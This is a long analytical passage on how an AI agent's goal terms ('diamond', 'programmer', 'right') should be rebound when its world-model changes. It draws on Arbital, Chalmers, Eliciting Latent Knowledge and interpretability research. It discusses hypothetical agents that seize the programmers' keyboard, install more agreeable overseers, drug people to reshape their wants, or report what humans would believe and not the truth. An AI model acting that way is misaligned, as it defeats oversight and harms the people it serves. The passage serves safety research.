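The picture rule also has to refer to pictures that already exist. If "diamond" meant whatever causes pictures of diamonds in the outcome being judged, the term would describe a role that a printing press could fill. Arbital therefore calls for an analysis showing that the agent treats the boundaries of its goal categories as a historical fact, not as something its own decisions can change.

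Even with old pictures, the agent could be wrong about their cause. Arbital calls one such problem Christiano's hack. Suppose the agent can reason about superintelligent beings elsewhere and predicts that they will simulate many agents with exactly its experiences. It may then conclude that its pictures probably came from such a simulation, so "the cause of the pictures" is whatever those beings chose. This resembles AIXI-atomic's error, but the agent could make it even with no restriction on the physics it can consider.

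### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Almost all natural carbon is carbon-12, with six protons and six neutrons in each nucleus. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The designers of AIXI-atomic knew nothing about neutrons, so their definition doesn't settle whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond. Several ways of rebinding the definition give the same answer for carbon-12 but different answers in other cases.

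| What counts as diamond | Carbon-12 crystal | Carbon-14 crystal | Silicon crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any atoms bonded to four of their like | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, with six protons per atom | yes | yes | no |
| The same, with six protons and six neutrons per atom | yes | no | no |
| Whatever caused the pictures | yes | unclear | no |

Arbital's definitions of carbon are inconsistent. Its article on the diamond maximizer allows carbon any number of neutrons. But its article on ontology identification suggests searching a model for things made of six smaller things of one kind, six of another and six of a third. This description fits the electrons, protons and neutrons of carbon-12 but, read literally, excludes carbon-14.

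An agent could know everything about both isotopes and still not know whether to care about carbon-14 diamonds. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of whether we should care about it a great deal. People who have met only adult humans and rocks can easily tell persons from other things. Then they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than we do and lack recursive language, the ability to build phrases inside other phrases.

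Suppose we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities. Chimpanzees are persons if the definition requires only planning and empathy, but not if it requires recursive language. Whoever writes the definition decides how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without having thought about them.

An automatic method for rebinding would have to make the same decisions. *implications of automated ontology identification* asks where such a method could get the necessary information about our values if it had learned only from people's answers to objective questions. One reader's first reaction was that the information came from assuming that a true boundary exists. That may be right where people already agree on a boundary and the method only has to find it. But for carbon-14, as for jadeite, a boundary may not exist until somebody decides where to put it.

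Arbital suggests separating the formal problem from these decisions. We could first ask how to rebind "diamond" to at least carbon-12, and then how to identify doubtful cases and refer them to people. This would work well for diamond, since an agent that makes only carbon-12 crystals satisfies all four rules in the table. Leaving out the doubtful cases is less safe for persons, because an agent that counted only humans until told otherwise might treat chimpanzees as raw material in the meantime.

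### Asking the programmers

If the agent is unsure whether carbon-14 counts, Arbital recommends that it ask the programmers instead of optimising for a mixture of the possible meanings. As with the two senses of "water", asking helps only an agent that is uncertain about what people meant. An agent that simply valued carbon-14 diamond at 70% of the usual rate would have no reason to ask. The designers therefore have to build the agent to treat the meaning of "diamond" as something the programmers can tell it.

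The agent also has to know who the programmers are. If its definition says that programmers are made of carbon atoms, and it now believes that the universe contains only quantum fields, it may conclude that there are no programmers to give it the advice it now needs.

The designers could define the programmers by the agent's inputs, as whatever sends messages through a certain keyboard. No discovery in physics would make this definition out of date. But the agent could seize the keyboard and answer its own questions, and it would not recognise the programmers if they used a different one. Arbital also suggests identifying them as the agents that caused the AI's code to exist, a definition that does not depend on what programmers are made of.

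"Programmer" then raises the same choice as "diamond". If the word means whoever has authority over the agent in a given outcome, the agent could get convenient answers by putting someone more agreeable in charge. If it means the people who actually wrote the code, the agent can't replace them, but it will have nobody to ask after they die. The designers could avoid both problems by defining the word to mean the original programmers and the successors they freely choose, though the agent would then need to understand "freely".

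An unsigned comment on Arbital's article doubts that "programmer" would need special treatment. The commenter says the agent could learn what a programmer is under the new physics the same way it first learned it. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. This is plausible, since physicists who accepted quantum mechanics could still recognize their colleagues. The commenter also argues that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is in it. The commenter says nobody thinks this would work for real goals.

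The criticism is fair when applied to AIXI-atomic, but a learned concept can also go wrong. An agent that learned "programmer" from examples might have learned "person at this desk", much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and objects mainly to this way of describing it. According to Arbital, programmers might avoid the problem in practice if an AI's algorithms and representations stay fixed, or if the programmers can read the updates to its representation as quickly as it makes them.

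### An agent whose prior never changes

One objection is that an ideal reasoner would never have an ontological crisis. AIXI starts with every computable hypothesis and never adds another, so evidence can only change their weights. If its utility function covers all the hypotheses from the beginning, no discovery can leave its goal undefined. *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* describes Alex Mennen's proposal for such a version of AIXI, which gives each environment program its own utility function. That function can depend on what happens inside the program, not only on what the agent observes.

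But AIXI-atomic also has a fixed set of hypotheses and a utility function that covers all of them. It never has a crisis, yet it never tries to make diamonds in our world, so avoiding a crisis is not enough. Mennen's proposal could avoid AIXI-atomic's mistake, but the designers would have to specify how much diamond there is in each of infinitely many programs, which means solving the rebinding problem for every possible physics before switching the agent on.

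The proposal also depends on the true environment being one of the programs. A comment on *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* considers an environment at least as hard to compute as the agent itself. The agent's programs can then only approximate the environment, and the agent selects the ones that predict its inputs well, which may still be wrong about what it values. For example, if the agent never looks inside a vault, a program that treats the vault as empty may predict the webcam as well as one that treats it as full of diamonds.

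Any agent that is part of the world it models has this difficulty. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, considers an agent that tests every program up to a certain length, running each for at most *t* steps per turn. Testing them all takes more than *t* steps per turn, so simulating a universe that contains the agent does too. None of the programs it tests can simulate that universe, so the agent assigns zero probability to its own existence.

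It is also unclear which larger set of hypotheses would be safe. Soares notes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, seems computable to any finite precision, but that the world once looked Newtonian. A real agent has to use incomplete models and replace them as it learns, so its designers can't check in advance what "diamond" will refer to in each one.

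## A complete description of the world: whether it settles where a goal term applies

The designers of the diamond maximizer didn't know which physics their agent would discover, or what "diamond" would cover under each possible physics. Suppose the agent is given a complete and correct description of the world in the language of finished physics, which settles the first unknown. The description doesn't contain the word "diamond". The agent may now be able to find every diamond just by reasoning, or it may still need something that the description leaves out.

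Chalmers (2012), in *Constructing The World*, argues that reasoning from a complete description of the world would be enough to settle which things are diamonds, and almost everything else. He calls a truth scrutable from a set of basic truths, the base, if an ideal reasoner could work it out from them. The idea goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object would be uncertain about nothing. Laplace expected that intellect to calculate the future from the present. That calculation may be impossible in a quantum world, so Chalmers lets the base cover all of space and time.

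Truths about the reasoner itself cause another problem. If our world contains no such intellect, then that is a truth about our world, and no such intellect could live here and know it. Chalmers therefore makes the thesis conditional. The reasoner can stand outside the world it is considering, and only has to know what follows if the description is correct:

*There is a compact base B such that, for every truth S, an ideal reasoner could know a priori that if B holds, then S.*

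A compact base uses a limited stock of concepts and no tricks, such as packing the state of the whole world into the digits of one number. If the base did not have to be compact, the thesis would be trivial, because B could include "there is a diamond in the vault". The conditional is the same relation Chalmers uses to define primary intensions, so if the thesis is false, a complete description of a world may not always settle whether a word applies there.

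### The Cosmoscope

Chalmers illustrates the thesis with an imaginary device called the Cosmoscope, which stores the base and lets a person explore it. *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson 2001) describes an earlier version with three parts. A supercomputer holds the physical facts and calculates the larger-scale facts that follow from them. A virtual reality device gives the user any experience that the base mentions. Other tools let the user zoom in on any region and find out how the things there look, behave and fit together. The Cosmoscope can also calculate what would have happened in other circumstances, and it marks where the user is.

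Suppose a jeweller who has forgotten every fact about the world, but not what her words mean, points the device at a vault. It shows her a clear stone of bonded carbon, how the stone scatters light, what it would scratch, and how it relates to the stones that people in her town have called diamonds. She concludes that the vault contains a diamond. The device only stores the base and calculates from it, so if she can reach this conclusion with the device, an ideal reasoner could do so from the base alone.

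Nobody could hold a complete description of the world in mind. Chalmers and Jackson accept this but reply that "a priori" concerns what reasoning could show in principle, without limits on memory or time.

### The four parts of the base

Chalmers and Jackson call their base PQTI, after its four parts:

- **P** contains the truths of completed microphysics, including its laws.
- **Q** contains the truths about conscious experience, stating what it is like to be each conscious creature at each moment, along with any basic laws that connect experience with physics.
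- **T** is a "that's all" clause. It states that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require.
- **I** locates the reasoner, with two statements of the form "I am A" and "now is B", where A and B each describe exactly one individual or time.

P alone doesn't rule out angels, since a list of particles is compatible with other things existing too. T rules them out. From P and T together, a reasoner still can't work out whether it lives on Earth or Twin Earth if the universe contains both, so the base also needs I. The base includes Q because knowing whether something is red or hot arguably requires knowing what sort of experience it causes. Some philosophers think that Q follows from the rest, and Chalmers and Jackson include it so that they don't have to decide whether it does.

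Reasoning from the base takes two steps. The reasoner first works out the shape, mass, composition, behaviour, location and appearance of every large object, and then uses these to judge whether an object is, for example, a body of water or a tiger. The second step is the controversial one, because the first is mostly a change of scale.

Goal terms differ in how much of the base they need. If designers define diamond by the bonds between its carbon atoms, P covers the atoms, and T is needed only for totals such as "there are exactly 50 tonnes". A goal about "my users" also needs I. If a company runs 1,000 identical copies of an agent and tells each one to protect its users' data, an objective description lists every copy and all the people it serves, but a copy that doesn't know which one it is can't tell whose data to protect.

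| Goal term | Parts of the base it needs | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, defined by its atoms | P and T | a verdict on borderline cases such as carbon-14 |
| Diamond, as jewellers' customers learn the word | all four, since they go by how local samples look | the same |
| My users | P, T and I, and perhaps Q | truths about what people intend, if these don't follow from the base |
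| Pain | Q, or just P, T and I if these imply Q | nothing, if Q is in the base |
| Right | disputed | possibly moral principles |

Chalmers and Jackson limit their argument to ordinary truths about the natural world. They leave open whether PQTI implies truths about morality, mathematics or what people believe, though they are inclined to think it implies everything. This matters for the "my users" row, since whether somebody is a user, a tester or a thief depends partly on what they are trying to do. If moral truths don't follow from PQTI, Chalmers is willing to add moral principles to the base. The thesis then holds, but an agent with a goal about what is right would have to get those principles from somewhere other than a description of the physical world.

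### Applying a word without a definition

This doesn't require a definition of "diamond" in terms of physics. Chalmers and Jackson argue for this with a case from the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, so he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most readers conclude that it isn't knowledge.

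Readers need no further evidence to reach this verdict, so it is a priori that if the story is true, Smith lacks that knowledge. Yet nobody has a satisfactory definition of knowledge, despite decades of attempts. So people can judge whether a word applies from a description that doesn't use it, even without a definition. If anything, the definitions depend on the verdicts, since philosophers test proposed definitions against them.

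AIXI-atomic's definition of diamond failed when the agent's model of physics changed. Chalmers and Jackson give some reason to think that a competent speaker would still have applied the word correctly. But designers can't copy a speaker's ability to reach such verdicts into a program. They would have to train the agent until it had the same ability, and then find some way to check that it did.

### Whether the concept and the base are enough

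Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that microphysics implies even that water boils. Chalmers had argued that physicalism is false because physics can explain water transparently but can't explain consciousness that way. The philosopher Polger points out that water matters to this argument, because the contrast fails if nobody can explain water transparently either.

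Block and Stalnaker imagine a woman who has never heard of molecules. She receives a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling water. She still can't deduce that the stuff in the description is boiling, because for all she knows she lives on Twin Earth, where the word "water" applies to XYZ. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only information about her own location in the world, which is included in I, the indexical part of their complete description.

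Another example is ghost heat, a nonphysical substance that plays exactly the same part in warming things as molecular motion does. Block and Stalnaker say that if it existed alongside molecular motion, there would be two kinds of heat, so "heat is molecular motion" would be false although P is true. Scientists dismiss ghost heat because it complicates the theory for no gain, a judgement about method that P doesn't contain. Chalmers and Jackson answer that T already excludes ghost heat. They agree that people need to consider simplicity to find out that T is true, but deny that anyone who already has T needs to do so to apply the word "heat".

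These replies seem right, though they succeed partly because the base includes so much. The harder objection, from Block and Stalnaker, is that when we judge from the armchair what would count as water in some strange situation, we draw on everything our scientific culture has taught us. Someone who believes nature is tidy will look for a single underlying kind, while someone with other beliefs might accept a mixture. On this view, "water is H2O" is part of the best overall theory, and people don't reach it merely by analyzing the concept of water.

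Chalmers and Jackson respond with a dilemma. Let E be the belief that nature is tidy, and consider a full description of a world where E is false. E either still influences our verdict about what would count as water there or it doesn't.

1. If it does, then somebody who discovered that our world was untidy would reach the same verdict while knowing that E was false. A belief that they know to be false can't be what justifies the verdict. At most it explains how they came to have a concept that works this way.
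2. If it doesn't, then E matters only where the description itself shows that the world is tidy. In that case the reasoner gets E from the description and needn't bring it along.

This is a strong argument about justification, but its first branch should reassure a designer less than a philosopher. On that branch, a speaker's upbringing can shape which verdicts her concept yields. In Chalmers and Jackson's example, a city-dweller applies "water" to whatever comes out of taps, and a beach-dweller applies it to what is in the sea. Like Leverrier and his wife with "Neptune", they can reach different verdicts on the same description, and each will be right about her own word. An agent and its engineers could likewise share the complete description, reason perfectly and still disagree about what to protect.

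So both views have similar implications for the designer. On Block and Stalnaker's view, the agent needs the engineers' background beliefs to apply "water" as they do. On Chalmers and Jackson's view, it needs the engineers' concept of water, which it would probably acquire only through a similar background.

The two sides disagree more sharply about identities. Block and Stalnaker hold that "identities don't have explanations", and that we accept one because it makes the best sense of our evidence. Chalmers and Jackson think that someone who knew every truth about DNA's role in reproduction could deduce that genes are DNA. Suppose a sceptic agrees that Samuel Clemens published *Huckleberry Finn* under the name "Mark Twain", and that our use of the name traces back to him, but insists that Twain never existed. Chalmers and Jackson say that the sceptic isn't missing any fact, and that there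 is at most a decision to make about a word. That decision would matter for an agent whose job was to guard Mark Twain's manuscripts, because if it decided as the sceptic does, it could conclude that there were none to guard.

### Revising what seemed a priori

The thesis also assumes that some truths are a priori. Quine argued that people can give up any statement under enough pressure from experience. If he was right that there are no a priori truths, the conditional form of scrutability loses its point. Polger, reviewing the book, observes that Chalmers's view would then amount to saying that everything follows deductively from PQTI, which Chalmers himself doesn't find plausible.

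Chalmers replies by separating changes of mind from changes of meaning. He and Jackson had already given the core of this answer. If people reject a sentence that was once a priori for them because a word in it has changed meaning, they have not given up the old truth, but now use the sentence to express something else. One can test for a change of meaning by describing the discovery to speakers beforehand and asking what they would conclude if it were true. If their answer matches what they say after the discovery, they have applied the same concept to new information.

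"Rheumatism" is a case where the test may give no clear answer. As scientists learned more about the diseases behind a common group of symptoms, people began to use the word for the symptoms, not the diseases. Chalmers and Jackson suggest that it may have been indeterminate whether the earlier word meant the symptoms or the most common disease. Doctors could just as reasonably have reserved it for that disease. Chalmers and Jackson call such cases mild conceptual change, and say that the substantive questions stay the same whichever way people use the word.

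That is true for a medical researcher. But suppose a hospital's agent has the goal of treating rheumatism, and 300 patients have the symptoms, 200 of them because of the most common disease that causes them. The agent treats all 300 if "rheumatism" means the symptoms, but only 200 if it means that disease. The facts about the patients are the same either way, but on the second meaning 100 of them go without treatment.

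An agent could still use the test by recording its verdicts on an experiment's possible results before it reads the actual result. If its later usage contradicts the recorded verdict, its concept has probably shifted, and it should keep the earlier concept for its goal. If it had no verdict to record, it should ask its engineers. The method covers only results the agent can describe in advance, so it helps more with a chemical test than with a revolution in physics.

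### What scrutability gives each policy

An agent that keeps the referent needs the base for only one world, the actual one. According to Chalmers and Jackson, reasoning from the base yields even necessary truths such as "water is H2O", so the agent wouldn't need a separate source for those. The agent will never have the whole base, but it can assign probabilities to many candidate descriptions and apply the conditional to each, as the valley agent did with H2O and XYZ.

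The dispute about method affects which further evidence is useful to this agent. If scrutability holds, more observation will eventually settle what "water" refers to, except where the word itself is indeterminate. If Block and Stalnaker are right, the agent might know every physical fact about the lakes and still be unsure which of two ways to classify the liquid, because the facts fit both and its engineers' standards of simplicity favour one. In that case another chemical test wouldn't help, but talking to the engineers might help a lot.

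An agent that keeps the role needs the thesis to hold much more widely, because it must determine whether its goal term applies in every outcome it considers. Chalmers and Jackson say in a note that concepts may apply determinately only to possibilities that are "not too far from home". An agent with modest powers would mostly consider valleys much like this one. A very capable agent could consider a valley whose inhabitants have replaced their bodies with machines that need no liquid, and it is doubtful that anything there is determinately "the clear drinkable liquid". The more an agent can change, the more often it will consider outcomes where its goal term does not clearly apply.

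### What the agent knows and what its designers can find out

Scrutability is a claim about an ideal reasoner who has the concept in question. It doesn't imply that a particular agent has that concept, or that designers could extract the answer from an agent that does. An agent could represent every atom in a vault without sorting them into diamonds and other things. Another could have the concept of a diamond and represent that the diamond is gone, while its designers see only a list of numbers, as they would with one of AIXI's unlabelled programs.

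*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra, takes up this problem from the designers' side. In its central example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and learns to predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, even though the system's predictions might depend on knowing about the swap.

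The designers therefore train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal state. They train it on situations where people can tell what happened, and hope that it will answer honestly in the others. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. One translates the information in the system's internal state into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

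| Situation | Can people label it? | Translator's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Imitator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | yes | yes | yes |
| A theft in full view | yes | no | no |
| A theft hidden by a picture | no | no | yes |

Nothing in the first two rows favours the translator, just as nothing in CoinRun's training levels favoured the coin. Christiano, Xu and Cotra considered ways to make training favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that take a long time to compute, and described how each could fail. They asked only for honest answers to questions that have clear answers, so even a perfect solution would not settle the case of the carbon-14 crystal.

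Scrutability, even if true, gives an agent's designers little help with their problem, and solving that problem would help them greatly whether or not scrutability is true. A Cosmoscope works because its user has the concept of diamond and sees neutral information in a form she can understand. In the vault case, neither the person nor the system has both the concept and the information.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried the idea on language models. Without using human labels, they searched a model's internal activity for a direction that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later showed that such methods can fail in basic ways. They also pointed out that many properties besides truth meet the opposite-values condition, including what most people believe, which is close to the imitator's answer. The 2026 paper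 on the impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge states this difficulty in general form.

### Reading beliefs and goals from a model

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that explaining an AI system in terms of its inner workings takes more than finding concepts, which is what much interpretability research looks for. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because the system could represent a war as something that has happened, something that might happen or something to bring about. Propositional interpretability aims to recover both the proposition and the system's attitude to it, such as belief, probability or goal.

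Chalmers's long-term target is a thought log, a running list of an AI system's most important attitudes, such as its goals and judgements. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. In 1974, David Lewis posed a similar problem about a man called Karl, asking how to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but engineers have nearly all the computational facts about their own systems, so Chalmers thinks the problem is more practical for AI. He still expects it to take decades.

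The existing methods each cover part of the problem. Some researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the world from a network's activity. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, researchers used probes to identify which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity for one square from black to white, the network's moves changed accordingly. But they needed to know the true state of the board to train each probe, and in the hidden theft, the designers don't know the true state of the vault.

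Sparse auto-encoders, which re-express a network's activity as a few active units out of a huge number, don't need a separate probe for each fact. A 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet used 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge constantly. Chalmers notes that other bridges could also activate it. He also doubts that every unit stands for a concept the system has, since a unit for sycophancy may be active whenever the model flatters someone, even if the model has no concept of flattery. A unit for diamond could mislead designers in the same two ways, because it might also respond to glass, or it might mark something the agent does around diamonds.

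Chalmers warns against treating a model's written reasoning as a ready-made log, because it often misstates why the model gave its answer and probably omits a lot. He also finds that most methods deal with belief and hardly address goals.

Philosophers have proposed two main principles for deciding what an inner state represents. Under the information principle, a state represents diamonds if it reliably occurs when diamonds are around, and under the use principle, if it drives behaviour directed at them. In the vault, the information principle can't decide between "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond", because the two always went together before the hidden theft. The use principle might, because the designers could switch the state off and see whether the system searches the vault or adjusts the camera.

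Chalmers also considers words like "water", whose referent depends on the system's surroundings. He suggests that for most purposes a log could record a description such as "the clear liquid around here", without much loss of explanatory power. This works well for predicting what an agent will do today, but it records the role. An agent that keeps the role as the meaning of "water" and one that keeps the referent could therefore both have the log entry "Goal: there is plenty of the clear liquid around here", though only the first would count the factory's refill as meeting its goal. To tell them apart, the designers would need another kind of entry, such as "Judge: if the factory refills the lakes, my goal is met", and an agent may not form that judgement until somebody proposes the refill.

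## Right: a value term tied to what people want

Chalmers and Jackson left open whether a complete description of the world implies which acts are right. It would if rightness depended on what people want, because the description covers people's minds. Such a theory should appeal to engineers who want an agent to do the right thing but can't write down what that is, since the agent could work it out by studying the people around it. But an agent that can find out what people want can often change it too, so the choice between keeping the term's role and keeping its referent is more dangerous here than it was for water.

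### Valuing under ideal conditions

A dispositional theory of value defines values by the attitudes people are disposed to take. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) says that a thing of the appropriate category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. He then has to specify what valuing is, which category he means, what makes conditions ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds in every possible world. He takes valuing something to be wanting to want it, so an addict can crave a drug without valuing it.

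The theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology. People can still be wrong about what they would value in ideal conditions, just as they can be wrong about whether they would like a city they have never visited.

Lewis wrote the paper for a symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), in which Michael Smith explains why theories of this kind are attractive. Three claims seem plausible but hard to combine:

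- The judgement that an act is right expresses a belief.
- Anyone who makes that judgement has some motive to do the act.
- Motives consist partly of desires.

A belief about how things are and a desire to act are separate states, so it is unclear why anyone with the belief must also have the desire. A dispositional theory connects them by taking the belief that an act is right to be a belief about what we would favour in suitable conditions. Smith accepts that exhausted or despairing people may see what is right and not feel like doing it, so he concludes that the connection holds only for people who are rational in this respect.

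The question about other possible worlds matters most for an agent, because it has to score outcomes in which people's dispositions differ. "We" could mean people as they are in the outcome, or people as they actually are:

- Flexible form: U(w) = the extent to which *w* contains what the people in *w* would value.
- Rigid form: U(a, w) = the extent to which *w* contains what the people in *a* would value.

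An agent that uses the flexible form keeps the role of "right", and one that uses the rigid form keeps the referent.

### A drug in the lakes

Leaving ideal conditions aside for now, suppose the engineers tell the valley agent to do what is right by the residents. The residents want clean lakes, good schools and shorter working hours, and the agent can satisfy 60% of these wants. It could also put a drug in the lakes that makes everyone want gravel, which the valley has plenty of. That would satisfy 100% of the residents' new wants and 10% of their old ones.

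| Act | Flexible form | Rigid form |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the residents' present wants | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Give them the drug | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The flexible form favours the drug, and the rigid form favours serving the residents as they are. If the agent is unsure which form its engineers meant and gives the flexible one probability *q*, it expects the drug to score 0.1 + 0.9*q*, so it uses the drug if *q* is above 5/9 (about 0.56). It could ask the residents, but it has to do so before they drink the water, because afterwards they will be glad of the gravel.

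Hardly anyone thinks the drug would be right. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a pill that would make you think it right to murder children. The pill isn't harmless just because you would approve of the murders after taking it. Under the rigid form, the murders are still wrong, because "right" is fixed by the values you have now.

### A machine told to do what its maker wants

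Yudkowsky describes the same failure in a machine in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). A programmer builds an AI to do what he wants, and its utility function depends on both his desires and what exists. It assigns 20 points if he weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, 60 points if he strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y, and none if he wants one and gets the other. If X is hard to obtain, the AI does best by changing the programmer so that he strongly wants Y, then making a lot of Y. Since Y could be iron atoms, Yudkowsky concludes that this AI destroys the world.

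He thinks patches won't help. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it still has a reason to make him want something it can certainly provide. If the designers forbid it to change him at all, it can't talk to him, because conversation changes people. If they forbid particular ways of changing him, it has a reason to look for others.

In a comment on the essay, a reader suggested holding the programmer's desires fixed and letting only the quantities vary, which is the rigid form. If the programmer actually has a weak desire for X, then 20 units of X score 20, and 30 units of Y score nothing even if the AI could make him love Y.

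But the designers then have to specify which desires to hold fixed, and people can't fully describe their own values. Yudkowsky compares two calculators that are given "2 + 3". The first works out the sum, and the second works out what it is about to display, so any answer it gives is correct. He thinks people resemble the first, because they ask how to keep their friends from getting hurt or how everyone can have more fun, not what they will end up deciding.

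Now suppose this calculator wants to build an AI to answer its question, but can't read its own transistors and so can't print the question out. It would be a mistake to tell the AI to answer whatever the calculator asks, because the AI could then change the question to an easy one. The AI has to find the question in the transistors as they are now and keep working on that one.

Another commenter doubted that people are so attached to their present desires. Ascetics train themselves to want less, and many people might take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. The rigid form can allow for this because it lets people's desires change and scores each change by the desires they already have. Someone who wants to be healthy has a reason to take the pill, but the valley's residents have no such reason to start wanting gravel.

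### Whether this is rigid designation

The philosopher Richard Chappell interprets Yudkowsky's view using Kripke's distinction between what a word refers to and how people fix its reference. On this reading, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things such as friendship and happiness. It has that meaning because the speaker would want those things after some idealisation. The speaker's desires fix the word's reference but aren't part of what it refers to, just as visual impressions help people pick out light without being light.

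So murder would still be wrong if Chappell had the desires of a serial killer. That other Chappell could truly say "murder is right", but he would be speaking a slightly different language.

Yudkowsky later rejected the label. In an essay about fairness, he imagines three people who find a pie that nobody owns, and says it is fair for each to get a third. One of them wants the whole pie and uses "fair" to suit himself. Yudkowsky cares about equal division itself, whatever people call it, and doesn't think the word "fair" inherently refers to it.

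Several readers replied that he had misunderstood the term. Rigidity concerns how one speaker's word behaves across possible worlds, so it doesn't require all speakers to use the word in the same way. When Chappell restated his reading with this distinction, Yudkowsky said it sounded good but asked for a version that avoided the word "reference". They seem to disagree about little of substance, but Yudkowsky's point is useful to an engineer because an agent needs the fixed question and could do without the word "right".

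Chappell explained the view without accepting it. One of his objections is that it makes people infallible about their most basic values. If "right" refers to whatever a speaker would want after idealisation, then speakers can know without investigation that whatever they would want after idealisation is right. But it seems possible to be wrong even about that.

### The worry about contingency

Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it comes "too close for comfort". He doubted that the rigid form removes this problem, although it appears to, since it ties values to our actual dispositions. The reason is easiest to see in a table like the one for water.

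| | Judged in a world whose people would value kindness | Judged in a world whose people would value cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual people would value kindness** | kindness | kindness |
| **Actual people would value cruelty** | cruelty | cruelty |

If we are in the top row, no change in people's attitudes can make cruelty right. But the diagonal still goes from kindness to cruelty. If we discovered that we would value cruelty in ideal conditions, the rigid form would commit us to saying that cruelty is right and always has been. Most philosophers accept the corresponding conditional about XYZ and water, but far fewer people would accept the one about cruelty.

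Some philosophers therefore think that "right" and "ought" behave differently from "water". Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, reports a suggestion by Hattiangadi and Chappell that normative concepts are "super-rigid", meaning that they pick out the same thing in every cell of the table. Their primary and secondary intensions are then both constant.

Suppose the valley agent predicts that the residents, after ideal reflection, would want to drive out newcomers. If "right" has the rigid dispositional form, the agent has discovered that driving them out is right. If "right" is super-rigid, the agent can treat the prediction as evidence that the residents would be mistaken, and it no longer has to choose between role and referent because both give the same answer. But it then needs a source of information about what is right other than the residents, such as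 the moral principles that Chalmers was willing to add to his base.

Rigidity also weakens the connection with motivation that made dispositional theories attractive. After the drug, the residents could learn what is right, in our sense, and have no wish to do it, without any fault in their reasoning. López de Sa (2006) argues that realism about values, including the dispositional kind, can't account for such a connection. He also urges people who think they have no intuitions in favour of the flexible view to reconsider.

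### Fixing the process and not the verdicts

An agent that always served people's values as they stood when it was built might preserve some terrible ones. In an example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks give instructions to a superintelligent machine. They might tell it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle, and their descendants would have to live with the result.

The reply is that designers can fix the process by which people revise their values and leave open the verdicts it reaches. Arbital calls the result of such a process a person's extrapolated volition. If a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade because you predict that your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Yudkowsky's version of the theory extends this by asking what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments,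 and understood and controlled themselves better.

For the Greeks' machine, suppose the scores are as follows.

| Act | What people want in the outcome | What the Greeks want now | What the Greeks would want after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange glorious battles | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Keep the peace | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Drug everyone to want gravel | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the flexible form, the right choice is the drug. Under the rigid form, it is the battles if the form is applied to what people want now, and keeping the peace if it is applied to what they would want on reflection. Lewis's definition already mentions ideal conditions, so the objection that the rigid form locks in people's mistakes applies only to a version that omits those conditions.

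Arbital compares rightness with the number of apples on a table. People can miscount six apples and later correct themselves, and a pill that makes someone see seven doesn't add an apple. Likewise, "right" refers to the output of a fixed but very complicated function, which people's brains compute imperfectly. People's actual minds determine which function it is, so imagining having a different mind doesn't change it. An AI that modelled those actual minds well could therefore tell people something true about what is right.

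The agent also has a reason to study people before acting. Suppose the Greeks' machine thinks it equally likely that reflection would change their wants as in the table or leave them as they are. Battles then score 0.55 on average and peace 0.6, so without further study it keeps the peace. If it could find out first, it would score 0.8 or 0.9, an average of 0.85. The drug would damage the evidence it needs, which is in the Greeks' minds.

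### Arguments and pills

Specifying the process requires a rule for which changes of mind count as reflection. Arbital notes that some patterns of rotating spirals might change a person's mind by hacking the brain, so the function has to include the person's own standards for telling valid arguments from things that merely alter opinions.

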